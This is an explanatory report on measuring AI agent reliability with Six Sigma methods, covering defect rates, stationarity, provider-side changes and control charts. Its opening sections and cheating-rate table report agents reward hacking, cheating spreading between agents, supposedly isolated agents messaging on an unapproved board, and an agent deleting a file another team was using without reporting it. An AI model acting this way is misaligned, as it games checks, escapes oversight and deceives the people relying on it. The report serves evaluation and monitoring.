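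Runs can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check) in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These rates correspond to sigma levels of 1.7 and 3.6. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems with an empty shared record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

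Starting every run fresh, with no shared notes or workspace, removes this kind of influence as long as the isolation holds, but sometimes it fails. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Counting those agents as 1,200 independent runs would have been a serious error. The customer also needs to know how the agents will work after the sale, because a failure rate measured on isolated runs is weak evidence of how often a team of agents that read each other's files will fail.

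### Thirteen votes and 3.4 defects per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the vendor Lyzr and reports a six-sigma defect rate of 3.4 DPMO, at 80% lower cost than expensive reasoning models.

The system first splits a task into small actions, each with one correct answer. Reconciling an invoice with a contract took eight actions, including extracting the line items and checking the maintenance fees. Inexpensive models then carry out each action five times in parallel. Software groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote, and the largest group wins. If that group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds four votes at a time, up to a total of 13. Finally, a language model picks the best answer from the winning group.

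The reliability comes from majority voting. If each vote is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of 13 is wrong when at least seven votes are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(13, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹³⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 13

C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 13 votes are wrong. The next table compares the published figures with this formula's results at an error rate of 5% per vote.

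| Votes | DPMO in the paper | DPMO from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 11 | none | 5.8 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Patel and colleagues present the figure of 3.4 DPMO among their experimental results, but they explain in the appendix that their DPMO figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". They state no number of trials, and they give the same 3.4 for invoices, support tickets and contracts. The formula does not produce 3.4 either, because it gives 5.8 with 11 votes and 1.0 with 13. The published figure is the Six Sigma threshold. Wheeler (2015) asked in the subtitle of *The Parts-Per-Million Problem* when a computation results in a number, which is a question that applies here. Showing 3.4 DPMO by counting errors would have taken 881,000 independent actions without one error.

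The calculation for 13 votes also assumes that every action gets 13 votes. Under the published algorithm, voting ends after five votes if three of them agree, because 60% agreement is enough. Three matching wrong answers therefore win. On a yes-or-no question, wrong answers always match, so the failure rate stays near the 1,158 per million of plain five-way voting. The paper's worked examples follow a stricter rule, in which 3–2 and even 4–1 splits lead to more votes. If 3–2 splits trigger more votes but 4–1 splits don't, four matching wrong answers are accepted in about 30 actions per million, nine times the Six Sigma rate.

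The share of actions for which the system asked for more votes provides a rough check on the model. Patel and colleagues put this share at 11%. With independent errors of 5%, the published rule would trigger extra votes in at most 0.12% of actions. A rule triggered by 3–2 splits would do so in 2.3%, and one triggered by any disagreement would do so in 23%. None of these is close to 11%. The grouping software may have separated some correct answers because they were worded differently, but the votes may also have been less accurate or less independent than the formula requires.

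The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Two models can misread the same ambiguous clause in the same way, and then adding votes doesn't help. In Mehta's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the majority answer from three runs was hardly more accurate than a single run.

The paper reports the correlation between two votes' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes always err together. It is 0.42 for repeated votes of one model, 0.18 when the temperature varies, and about 0.08 for models from different families. At an error rate of 5%, even a correlation of 0.08 means that if one vote is wrong, the next has a 12.6% chance of being wrong. The system also uses only three models, so at least five of any 13 votes come from the same model.

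Patel and colleagues give a bound for this case, where ρ is the correlation:

failure rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × rate with independent votes + ρ × p

With their own ρ of 0.08 and 13 votes, the right-hand side is 0.92 × 1.0 + 0.08 × 50,000, or about 4,000 defects per million. That is 4.2 sigma, and more than a thousand times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which adding votes does not reduce.

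The proof behind the bound covers only one pattern of correlation, in which the votes on an action either all share one outcome or are all independent. If the difficulty of actions instead varies smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same average error and correlation, the majority of 13 is wrong in about 1,900 actions per million. Other patterns with a correlation of 0.08 give rates well above 4,000 per million. The exact rate is uncertain, but in all of these cases it is far above 3.4 per million.

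Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This is an algebra mistake. Setting the bound equal to 3.4 per million and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (3.4 − 1.0) / (50,000 − 1.0) ≈ 0.00005

The formula in the paper gives 1 − ρ, the share of actions on which the votes must be independent. The paper's example also uses 11 votes, which miss the target even with no correlation.

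A second error concerns long tasks. Patel and colleagues calculate that at 3.4 DPMO per action, a workflow could have 29,400 actions and still succeed 99.99% of the time. The correct number is 29, because 0.0001 / 0.0000034 is about 29. A workflow of 29,400 actions would succeed about 90% of the time. The result also depends on what counts as an opportunity. If each action counts as one, the eight-action invoice task would fail in about 27 runs per million even if every action met the Six Sigma standard.

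Voting may still be worth using. It removes random errors, and a divided vote is a useful signal. In one of the paper's examples, a divided vote prompted a person to review a security report. The benefit of voting is also fairly easy to test. About 2,600 independent actions without a failure would support the claim that five-way voting reduces failures to 1,158 per million. A tester should treat the whole voting system as one agent and count failures in its final results, because that count includes the effect of any correlation between votes.

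### Cheating rates on the sigma scale

The conversion can be applied to current test results from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model's figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

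| Model | Runs with cheating | DPMO | Sigma level | Without the 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11,000 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 41,000 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186,000 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

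The sigma column puts agents on a scale that factory buyers already know, so they could compare an agent with a supplier of castings. It adds nothing else, and it makes the differences between models look smaller. The worst model cheats in 78 times as many runs as the best, but its sigma level is about a third as high. The steps are also unequal. Going from three sigma to four cuts failures by a factor of 11, while going from five to six cuts them by a factor of 68.

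The added 1.5 is plainly misleading at the bottom of the table, where Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in most of its runs and still gets a positive sigma level. An agent that cheated in half its runs would get a sigma level of 1.5.

The DPMO column suggests a precision that the test doesn't have. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 41,000 per million, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, or 3.8 to 2.9 sigma. The lower end of that interval is about level with Gemini 4 Neon and the upper end with GPT-6.2 Sol. To show with 95% confidence that an agent cheats in fewer than 0.8% of runs, a tester would need 373 independent runs without any cheating.

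The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% came from one of the 25 scenarios, a company whose work resembles that scenario would face a rate of 20%, or 2.3 sigma instead of 3.9.

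## Stationarity: in what sense agent runs change over time

A cheating rate of 0.8% describes only the period in which the testers measured it, however many runs support it. A customer who relies on it next month needs premise 4, that the process stays as it was. This premise fails only if the probabilities behind an agent's results change. An agent can give different answers to the same request while those probabilities stay the same, just as a die gives different numbers from throw to throw although its probabilities stay the same for years.

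### Stationary, independent and exchangeable

A sequence of results is stationary if any stretch of it, such as ten results in a row, has the same joint probability distribution whether it starts today or next month. Results are independent if knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. They are exchangeable if every ordering of the same results is equally probable. If one of three exchangeable runs failed, it is equally likely to have been the first, second or third.

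Independent results from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and an infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary. The converse of each statement is false, as four hypothetical agents illustrate.

| Agent | Stationary | Independent | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with probability 0.9 in every run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider picks one of two model versions at random for each account and never switches | Yes | No | Yes |
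| Outages start at random and last several hours | Yes | No | No |
| Success probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6 on 1 March | No | Yes | No |

All four give random results, but only the last one changes over time. The agent with two possible versions can still mislead a buyer. Early failures suggest that the tester's account has the worse version, and therefore that later runs are more likely to fail. Ten thousand runs on that account would measure its version very precisely but show nothing about the other one, which the customer's account may get. With the random outages, the long-run failure rate stays the same, but a test that falls between two outages misses them.

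The run counts behind a sigma level are valid only if the runs are independent. A customer who uses the result as a forecast also needs later runs to be exchangeable with the tested ones. This means that if someone mixed the two sets of results and removed the dates, nobody could separate them again better than by chance.

Measurements of a commercial model illustrate random variation without change over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Identical requests gave slightly different values, because of the batching effect described in the first section and because successive requests can go to different processors, but each value fluctuated around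 its average.

### What an operator can freeze

Runs are nearly exchangeable if an operator fixes the model snapshot, settings, prompt and tools, restores the database before each run, clears the agent's memory, and draws tasks at random from a fixed set. Only the state of the provider's servers then distinguishes earlier runs from later ones. The table lists what can make runs less exchangeable.

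| Source of change | Can the operator freeze it in a test? | And in daily use? |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Yes, with a dated snapshot | Yes, until the provider retires the snapshot |
| Serving hardware and software | Only on the operator's own servers | Only on the operator's own servers |
| Load on shared servers | No, but runs can cover a whole week | No |
| The agent's own software | Yes | Yes, if the operator controls updates |
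| Tools and data | Yes, with saved copies | Rarely |
| Mix of tasks | Yes | No |
| Memory carried between runs | Yes, by clearing it | Yes, but the agent loses what it has learned |

The first row depends on trusting the provider. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves and is not publicly disclosed. It examines nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models for others. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented a name that pins one snapshot. Only two published a list of the snapshots to which their aliases currently point. None published information that would let an outsider check that the model being served is the one in the safety documents. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access, and a co-author audited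 the evidence. The findings therefore concern disclosure, and a company may keep its snapshots fixed without being able to prove it to a customer.

Even a version pin that holds the model fixed covers only part of the configuration. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the model itself, such as further training or storing its weights at lower precision, from changes to the system around it. The provider can revise a hidden system prompt, a safety filter or the rules that route requests without changing the model's name. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed doesn't prevent any of these changes, because it only reduces sampling variation within a snapshot.

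Freezing the tools and data in a test makes the result easier to repeat, but the more tightly a tester controls the environment, the less the result covers of what the customer will meet. For example, a tester who restores the same copy of an airline's database before every run makes the test stationary, but the customer's agent will work with a database that changes every minute.

A change in the mix of tasks can alter the success rate even if the agent doesn't change. Agent C from the section on consistency succeeds with probability 0.95 on easier tasks and 0.70 on harder ones. Its success rate is 90% with 80% easier tasks, and 82.5% with 50% easier tasks. No provider can prevent this, but if the supplier reports the success rate for each kind of task separately, the customer can correct for it by weighting those rates by the current mix.

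Memory makes runs depend on their place in the sequence. An agent that writes notes for itself may improve with experience or get worse as wrong notes pile up, so run 500 is not exchangeable with run 5. Clearing the notes between runs removes this dependence, but some customers buy an agent because it learns. In that case, the tester can treat a sequence of 500 tasks as one run and repeat it several times, starting each time with an empty memory. The sequences are then exchangeable, although the tasks within each are not. However, 5,000 tasks yield only ten observations this way.

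### A daily and weekly rhythm in GPT-4o

Load on shared servers is the one source of change in the table that varies with the time of day and the day of the week. People use language models more in working hours than at night or on weekends. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) suggests that a provider under heavy load might save computing power by shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed model, which could make the answers worse.

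To test for such a rhythm, they sent one dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They kept the prompt and settings fixed, with the temperature at 1. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, asks which of four statements about two batteries and two bulbs are correct. Only one is, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly selected or left out. In a pilot, the model had neither always solved this question nor always failed it.

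The 6,930 runs had a mean score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260. Scores had no significant trend over the three months in a regression (p = 0.303), and the weekly averages barely changed, so there was no sign of gradual drift for this snapshot and this question.

Tschisgale and Wulff then averaged the ten scores at each time point and used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths and measures how much each contributes to the variance. A daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends should produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours. They found six significant waves, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours, but no peak at 24 hours. Together the six waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance, and the combined wave swung by 0.139 between its lowest and highest points, on a scale from 0 to 1.

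The 20.3% refers to the variance of averages of ten runs, from which most of the random variation has already gone. The share for single runs follows from the published figures:

variance of single runs = 0.260² = 0.0676

variance of the six waves = 0.0014, which is 20.3% of 0.0069

share of single-run variance = 0.0014 / 0.0676 ≈ 2%

The share calculated from the published amplitudes is even smaller. A sine wave of amplitude A has a variance of A²/2, so the six amplitudes of 0.014 to 0.017 give a combined variance of 0.0007, or about 1% of the total. At least 98% of the variation between single runs is therefore unrelated to the day or the hour. The σ of all the data would exceed the σ within a time point by 1% at most, so Ppk would be about 1% lower than Cpk. JMP's stability index would be 1.01, compared with about 1.4 for the unstable coating process.

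The rhythm itself is also doubtful. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies, each at the 5% level, and Tschisgale and Wulff describe no correction for the number of tests. Pure noise would push about four frequencies over the threshold on average, and six or more in roughly a quarter of such studies. The total variance is also evidence against a rhythm. If runs were independent and their mean were constant, averages of ten runs would have a variance of 0.0676 / 10, or 0.0068. The observed variance was 0.0069, whereas a real rhythm with a variance of 0.0014 should have raised it to about 0.0080.

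A rhythm of the reported size would matter, though, for large tests done in one sitting. A thousand runs within an hour would estimate the mean score with a standard error of 0.008, but the rhythm would typically shift that mean by 0.026 to 0.037, so the confidence interval would be far too narrow. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over one or more full weeks. This is good advice even for someone who doubts the rhythm exists, because the same number of runs costs no more when spread out.

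Tschisgale and Wulff tested one older model on one multiple-choice question, which is limited evidence about agents. A rhythm too weak to matter in a single answer could build up over the many steps of an agent's run, or be absent in other models and on other tasks. They also had no locally hosted model for comparison, so load is only a possible explanation for the rhythm.

### Tests over eighteen months and over five days

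Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) found much larger changes in a longer study, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave GPT models the same prompts and test set several times over 18 months. The models had to predict a compound's bandgap, which determines how well the compound conducts electricity, from its chemical formula. The error is in electronvolts (eV).

| Model | Mean error | Largest deviation from the mean |
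|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to a change at the provider on 20 November 2024, which shifted GPT-4o's performance within a day. Their table lists model families rather than dated snapshots, so an alias may have moved to a newer model. In that case, a pinned snapshot would have avoided the jump.

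The other three figures are harder to interpret. The largest of several deviations is above zero even for a stable process and tends to grow with the number of measurements, so some of the 9% to 19% may be ordinary scatter. The figures also can't show whether a model drifted slowly, jumped once or just fluctuated.

*Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin et al., 2026) reports a short test of an actual agent system. The agents analyse simulated particle collisions for signs of a new particle. One agent plans the work, another writes code, and two more review the code and the reasoning. The study repeated the task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. Average results were relatively stable. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service.

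Five runs failed on one day and four on another, which Diefenbacher and colleagues regard as normal fluctuation. This is reasonable with 16 runs a day, the number they used for each comparison. If every run had a constant 15% chance of failing, at least one of five days would have five or more failures about a third of the time. But the test could easily have missed a real change, because doubling the failure rate from 15% to 30% on one day would add only two or three failed runs.

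The weekend effect shows that stationarity can hold for one characteristic of a run and fail for another. A certificate for the agent's results could be valid all week while a certificate for its completion time is valid only on weekends. A supplier who certifies a time limit should test during the busiest hours.

### Changes on the provider's side

Most customers learn of a provider's changes only if the provider announces them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers may modify models for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that has been available continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions. DeepSeek recorded the upgrade to version 2.5 in its changelog, where an attentive customer could have seen it, but software that kept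 calling the same name got a different model.

To estimate how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Six of the ten providers accounted for 36 of these changes, and their endpoints averaged 1.2 changes each per year. If changes come at random at that rate, about a quarter of those six providers' endpoints will change within three months of a test.

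Nearly all the changes (34 of 37) affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. This doesn't show that closed models are more stable, because the method works only where a provider returns log probabilities, and most endpoints don't. Fireworks had the highest rate of any host, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. It also had the lowest disclosure score among the hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined a year later, but nine changes are too few to infer much from this.

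Some changes that such monitoring finds would not matter to a customer. The method can detect a single step of additional training, and it does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, so many of the 37 changes may not have affected success rates. The best evidence of changes that did affect quality comes from the providers' own accounts.

In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude models give worse answers. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and more from 29 August, until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes it as a routing error and says it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The other two bugs came from a misconfigured server and a fault in a compiler, the software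 that translates the model's calculations for a particular chip.

An agent makes many requests per run, so the effect of a routing error depends on whether it affects requests independently or the whole run at once. If each of 20 requests independently had a 16% chance of getting a bad response, 97% of runs would contain at least one. If all the requests in a run went to the same server, only 16% of runs would be affected, but every response in those runs would be bad. In both cases, an average of 16% of responses would be bad.

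Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Customers can't easily check that denial, but it is evidence against deliberate load-shedding at Anthropic. It doesn't settle the cause of any rhythm in GPT-4o, which is another company's model.

The next documented case involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces spring 2026 complaints about the company's coding agent to three separate changes.

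| Change to Claude Code | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

The changes each started and ended on a definite date, but they affected different groups of users at different times. Their combined effect looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation". A chart of all users' results might well have looked like a slow, noisy drift. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

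The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a tester who started every run fresh and let it finish without a pause would never have triggered it. The instruction to keep replies short passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic removed it after one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which customers' own software uses to call the models. A company that had built its own agent on the API, with its own prompt and an explicit effort setting, would have avoided all three. This is a strong argument for choosing every setting explicitly, since someone else can change the defaults.

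System prompts can also change without the provider intending it. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

Outages are shorter and easier to notice. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 failed for roughly two hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). An agent that needs 20 successful requests and never retries would have failed in 88% of its runs during that time. Two retries per request would have cut this to about 2%, if the errors were independent. If the agent without retries runs evenly throughout the month, two such hours add about 2,400 failures per million runs, which alone would keep its sigma level for the month below 4.4. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude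 Fable 5.2* (2026) records another such outage on 27 November.

### Drift, cycles and steps

Agent runs can change gradually, periodically or suddenly, and the evidence so far suggests that sudden shifts are the main threat to premise 4. The largest shift in the 18-month study happened within a day, and the three changes to Claude Code each had a start and an end date. The pinned GPT-4o snapshot had no significant trend over three months, and its reported periodic pattern accounted for at most 2% of the variance between single runs.

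This is to be expected, because a model snapshot is a file of numbers that stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a cutting tool wears a little with every part. Processors fail and servers slow down, but a hosted model usually changes when an engineer installs something new.

The average success rate can still change gradually when the underlying changes are abrupt. If a provider moves its customers to a new version over two weeks, each request gets either the old version or the new one, but the average shifts over that period from the old version's success rate to the new one's. The 2025 routing error similarly affected few requests at first and more from late August. Slow drift can also come from the customer's side, as the mix of tasks changes or the agent accumulates notes.

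The published record probably exaggerates the role of step changes somewhat. Providers write incident reports about events with a cause and a date, and monitoring detects a jump more easily than a slow decline of the same size. If one customer's refund requests had become more complicated since the spring, the change would show up only in that customer's own records, not in a provider's report.

Cycles, where they exist, are the least harmful of the three for a certificate. A process with a weekly cycle is not stationary from hour to hour, but if the cycle stays the same, every full week has the same mix of good and bad hours. A test that covers whole weeks evenly therefore gives a valid forecast for later weeks, though not for a particular Monday morning. With slow drift, the forecast gets worse as the test ages, but a supplier who knows the rate of drift can set an expiry date for the certificate.

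A step change comes without such warning. Earlier results from Claude Code were a fair guide to the next run until the day Anthropic lowered the default effort. Tschisgale and Wulff, and Venugopal and colleagues, both suggest that researchers who need long-term stability consider running open-weight models on machines they control. An operator who does this decides when the model and the serving software change, and can repeat the test before each update. If the model runs on somebody else's servers, the supplier can promise to retest after every announced change, but can detect unannounced ones only from the results.

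## Control charts for agents whose baseline moves

Whether someone would notice a change (premise 5) depends on how often a control chart of the agent's results gives false alarms and how long it takes to signal a real change.

### Failures per day

The usual chart for pass-or-fail results is the p-chart. Each point is the share of failed runs in one group, such as a day's work. As Minitab's *Methods and formulas for P Chart* explains, the chart assumes a binomial distribution, which describes independent runs that all fail with the same probability. With an average failure rate of p̄ and n runs per group, the control limits are

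p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

Suppose an agent settles 200 refunds a day and normally fails on 2% of them, or four a day. The daily failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points, so the three-sigma upper limit is 4.97%. Ten or more failures in a day (at least 5%) therefore raise an alarm. If the underlying failure rate hasn't changed, this happens about once in 134 days.

If the failure rate doubles to 4%, the agent fails eight times on an average day, which is still below the limit. The ten or more failures needed to trigger an alarm occur on 28% of days, so detection takes 3.6 days on average, and one time in ten it takes more than a week. Setting the alarm at 11 failures would cut false alarms to about one in 400 days but lengthen the average delay to 5.6 days. The lower limit is below zero, so this chart cannot signal an improvement.

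The customer also has to estimate the 2% from data. If it comes from 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could easily be 2.5%, in which case false alarms would occur about once a month.

### Small lasting shifts

A p-chart judges each day separately, so it stays silent through a whole week with eight failures a day. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from one run to the next. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) credits the method to Page, who proposed it in 1954. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version for pass-or-fail results, which can test whether a hospital's failure rate has risen. For the refund agent, this version amounts to

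new total = max(0, old total + x − 0.029)

where x is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The 0.029 lies between the normal rate of 0.02 and the doubled rate of 0.04, so the total keeps falling back to zero at the normal rate and climbs at the doubled one. An alarm threshold of about 7 gives the same false-alarm rate as the p-chart. The CUSUM delays in the table come from a standard approximation.

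| Failure rate | Chance of a p-chart alarm per day | Average days to alarm, p-chart | Average days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.7% | 134 | 134 |
| 3% | 8% | 12 | 8 |
| 4% | 28% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 8% | 96% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gain is modest because the p-chart already pools 200 runs into each point, and it is much larger when each point is a single measurement. In *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an ordinary chart takes 155 points on average to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation. A CUSUM takes 38, even though it also raises fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2.0 points against 2.6, so engineers often run both.

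### Days that differ by more than chance

An agent's failure probability may vary from day to day, for example because some days bring harder refund requests. The daily failure rates then vary more than the binomial distribution predicts (overdispersion), and a p-chart raises too many alarms.

Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, proposes measuring the scatter instead of assuming it. His p′ chart (pronounced "p prime") expresses each day's distance from the average in binomial standard deviations and takes the average difference between neighbouring days. Dividing this by 1.128, a constant that converts such differences into a standard deviation, gives a factor called σz. The new limits are

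p̄ ± 3 × σz × √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

*Chapter 14 Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* applies the correction to 20 weeks of data from British emergency departments, which saw about 95.3% of patients within four hours. With about 279,000 patients a week, the binomial limits lie only 0.12 percentage points either side of the average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. The measured σz of about 11 widens the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6%, which contain every week.

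If the refund agent's underlying failure rate varies between days with a standard deviation of one percentage point, an ordinary p-chart will raise a false alarm about every three weeks. Laney's correction, with a σz of 1.4, raises the upper limit to 6.2%, or 13 failures, and reduces false alarms to about one every three months. But it also lowers the daily chance of detecting a doubled failure rate from 28% to about 10%, so the average delay before detection grows to ten days.

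The correction treats the daily swings as normal, which is reasonable if they come from the mix of refunds. But the same calculation would also hide the changes if the provider switched the agent between two model versions from one day to the next. A single lasting shift is easier to see because it affects only one of the differences between neighbouring days and so barely widens the limits. The drift detectors used in machine learning give little help here. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* finds "little to no discussion of the process variation" in that literature.

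Daily rates can also vary less than the binomial distribution predicts. Minitab's *Overview for Laney P' Chart* warns that an ordinary p-chart then shows too few points outside its limits. Such low variation is likely when a tester repeats the same tasks every day, because many agents always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. Suppose that in a fixed set of 200 tasks the agent always fails on three and fails half the time on two more. It averages four failures a day and never has more than five. The upper limit is about six failures on a p′ chart, compared with ten on an ordinary p-chart. A tester can therefore detect a change in the agent sooner with a fixed set of tasks than with the same number of customer requests, but can't use the fixed set to detect a change in the requests.

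### When failures are rare

An agent's failures become less informative as it gets more reliable. At the five sigma rate of 233 failures per million, an agent with 200 runs a day fails about once in three weeks. The upper limit of a daily p-chart is then 0.35%, which is less than one failure in 200 runs, so every failure raises an alarm whether or not anything has changed.

A chart that signals only after two failures on the same day would give one false alarm in about two and a half years, but would take eight months on average to detect a doubled failure rate. A CUSUM chart with one false alarm a year would detect the same change in about ten weeks, or 14,000 runs.

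*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) explains that industries with extremely low defect rates have adopted charts of the time between events. For an agent, each point would be the number of runs since the last failure. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) adds that counting events over a fixed period always delays detection, because the count isn't complete until the period ends. Charting the gaps removes that delay, but failures are still infrequent, and even after the failure rate has doubled, the next one is 11 days away on average.

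### Continuous signals

Reducing an outcome to two values also discards information. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* notes that recording only whether a patient had a bad outcome by a fixed day, instead of how long the patient survived, can delay detection. Recording only whether an agent run succeeded likewise leaves out its duration, cost and number of tool calls.

The agent in the section on tolerances took 30 seconds per run, with a σ of 8 seconds. The average of 200 runs has a σ of 0.57 seconds, so an update that adds two seconds to the average run has a 70% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. This assumes that the daily averages differ only by chance. If the service is faster at weekends, the limits have to allow for that.

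Duration is a poor indicator of whether refunds are correct, so some monitors track what the agent writes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks the agent's written reasoning. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For the most critical agents, the monitor compares the average embedding of the latest 100 runs with that of at least 500 approved runs. This could reveal that an agent still approves the same share of credit applications but now gives different reasons. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

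Their simulation, which used artificial embeddings, also shows how easy it is to set such limits wrongly. A threshold based on the distance between two halves of the 500 approved runs flagged about 90% of unchanged agents instead of the intended 5%, because an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250. Redrawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs corrected the error.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM charts to signals from a run in progress. The method learns the normal pattern from healthy runs only, so nobody has to collect and label failures first, which is an advantage when an agent seldom fails. According to the paper, the strongest challenge to this approach comes from monitors that read a model's internal activity, which reportedly detect failures substantially earlier than is possible from its visible behaviour. Customers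 who rent a model usually cannot access that activity.

A continuous signal can show that an agent has changed long before a count of failures does, but it doesn't show whether the change did any harm. Grading a fresh sample of runs after an alarm is a sensible way to find out.

### Fixed and moving baselines

All of these charts compare new results with a baseline, but a learning agent's baseline may move for good reasons. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that answered questions from memory and asked each other for answers they lacked. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, such as today's weather. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than guessing. Agents that favoured recent answers did much better, so in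 this setting agents had to keep changing to perform well.

Helm and colleagues converted the agents' responses into embeddings and measured how much the whole group's behaviour differed between time points. They reduced these differences to a single number per time point and charted it with two kinds of limits. They calculated the fixed limits once, from time points 100 to 300, and recalculated the moving limits at every step from the latest 200 points.

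As the agents learned, the group's behaviour gradually moved away from the fixed baseline, and the chart raised repeated false alarms. With limits that moved as the agents learned, most points stayed within them. However, a chart with moving limits can also miss slow harmful change, and Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid this trade-off.

The evidence comes from a simulation with simple agents, all built on one small model. The calculation for each point on the chart also used data from later time points, so a live monitor would need a modified version. The theory assumes that a healthy system gives independent values from one fixed distribution, an assumption that Helm and colleagues say their own simulation violates.

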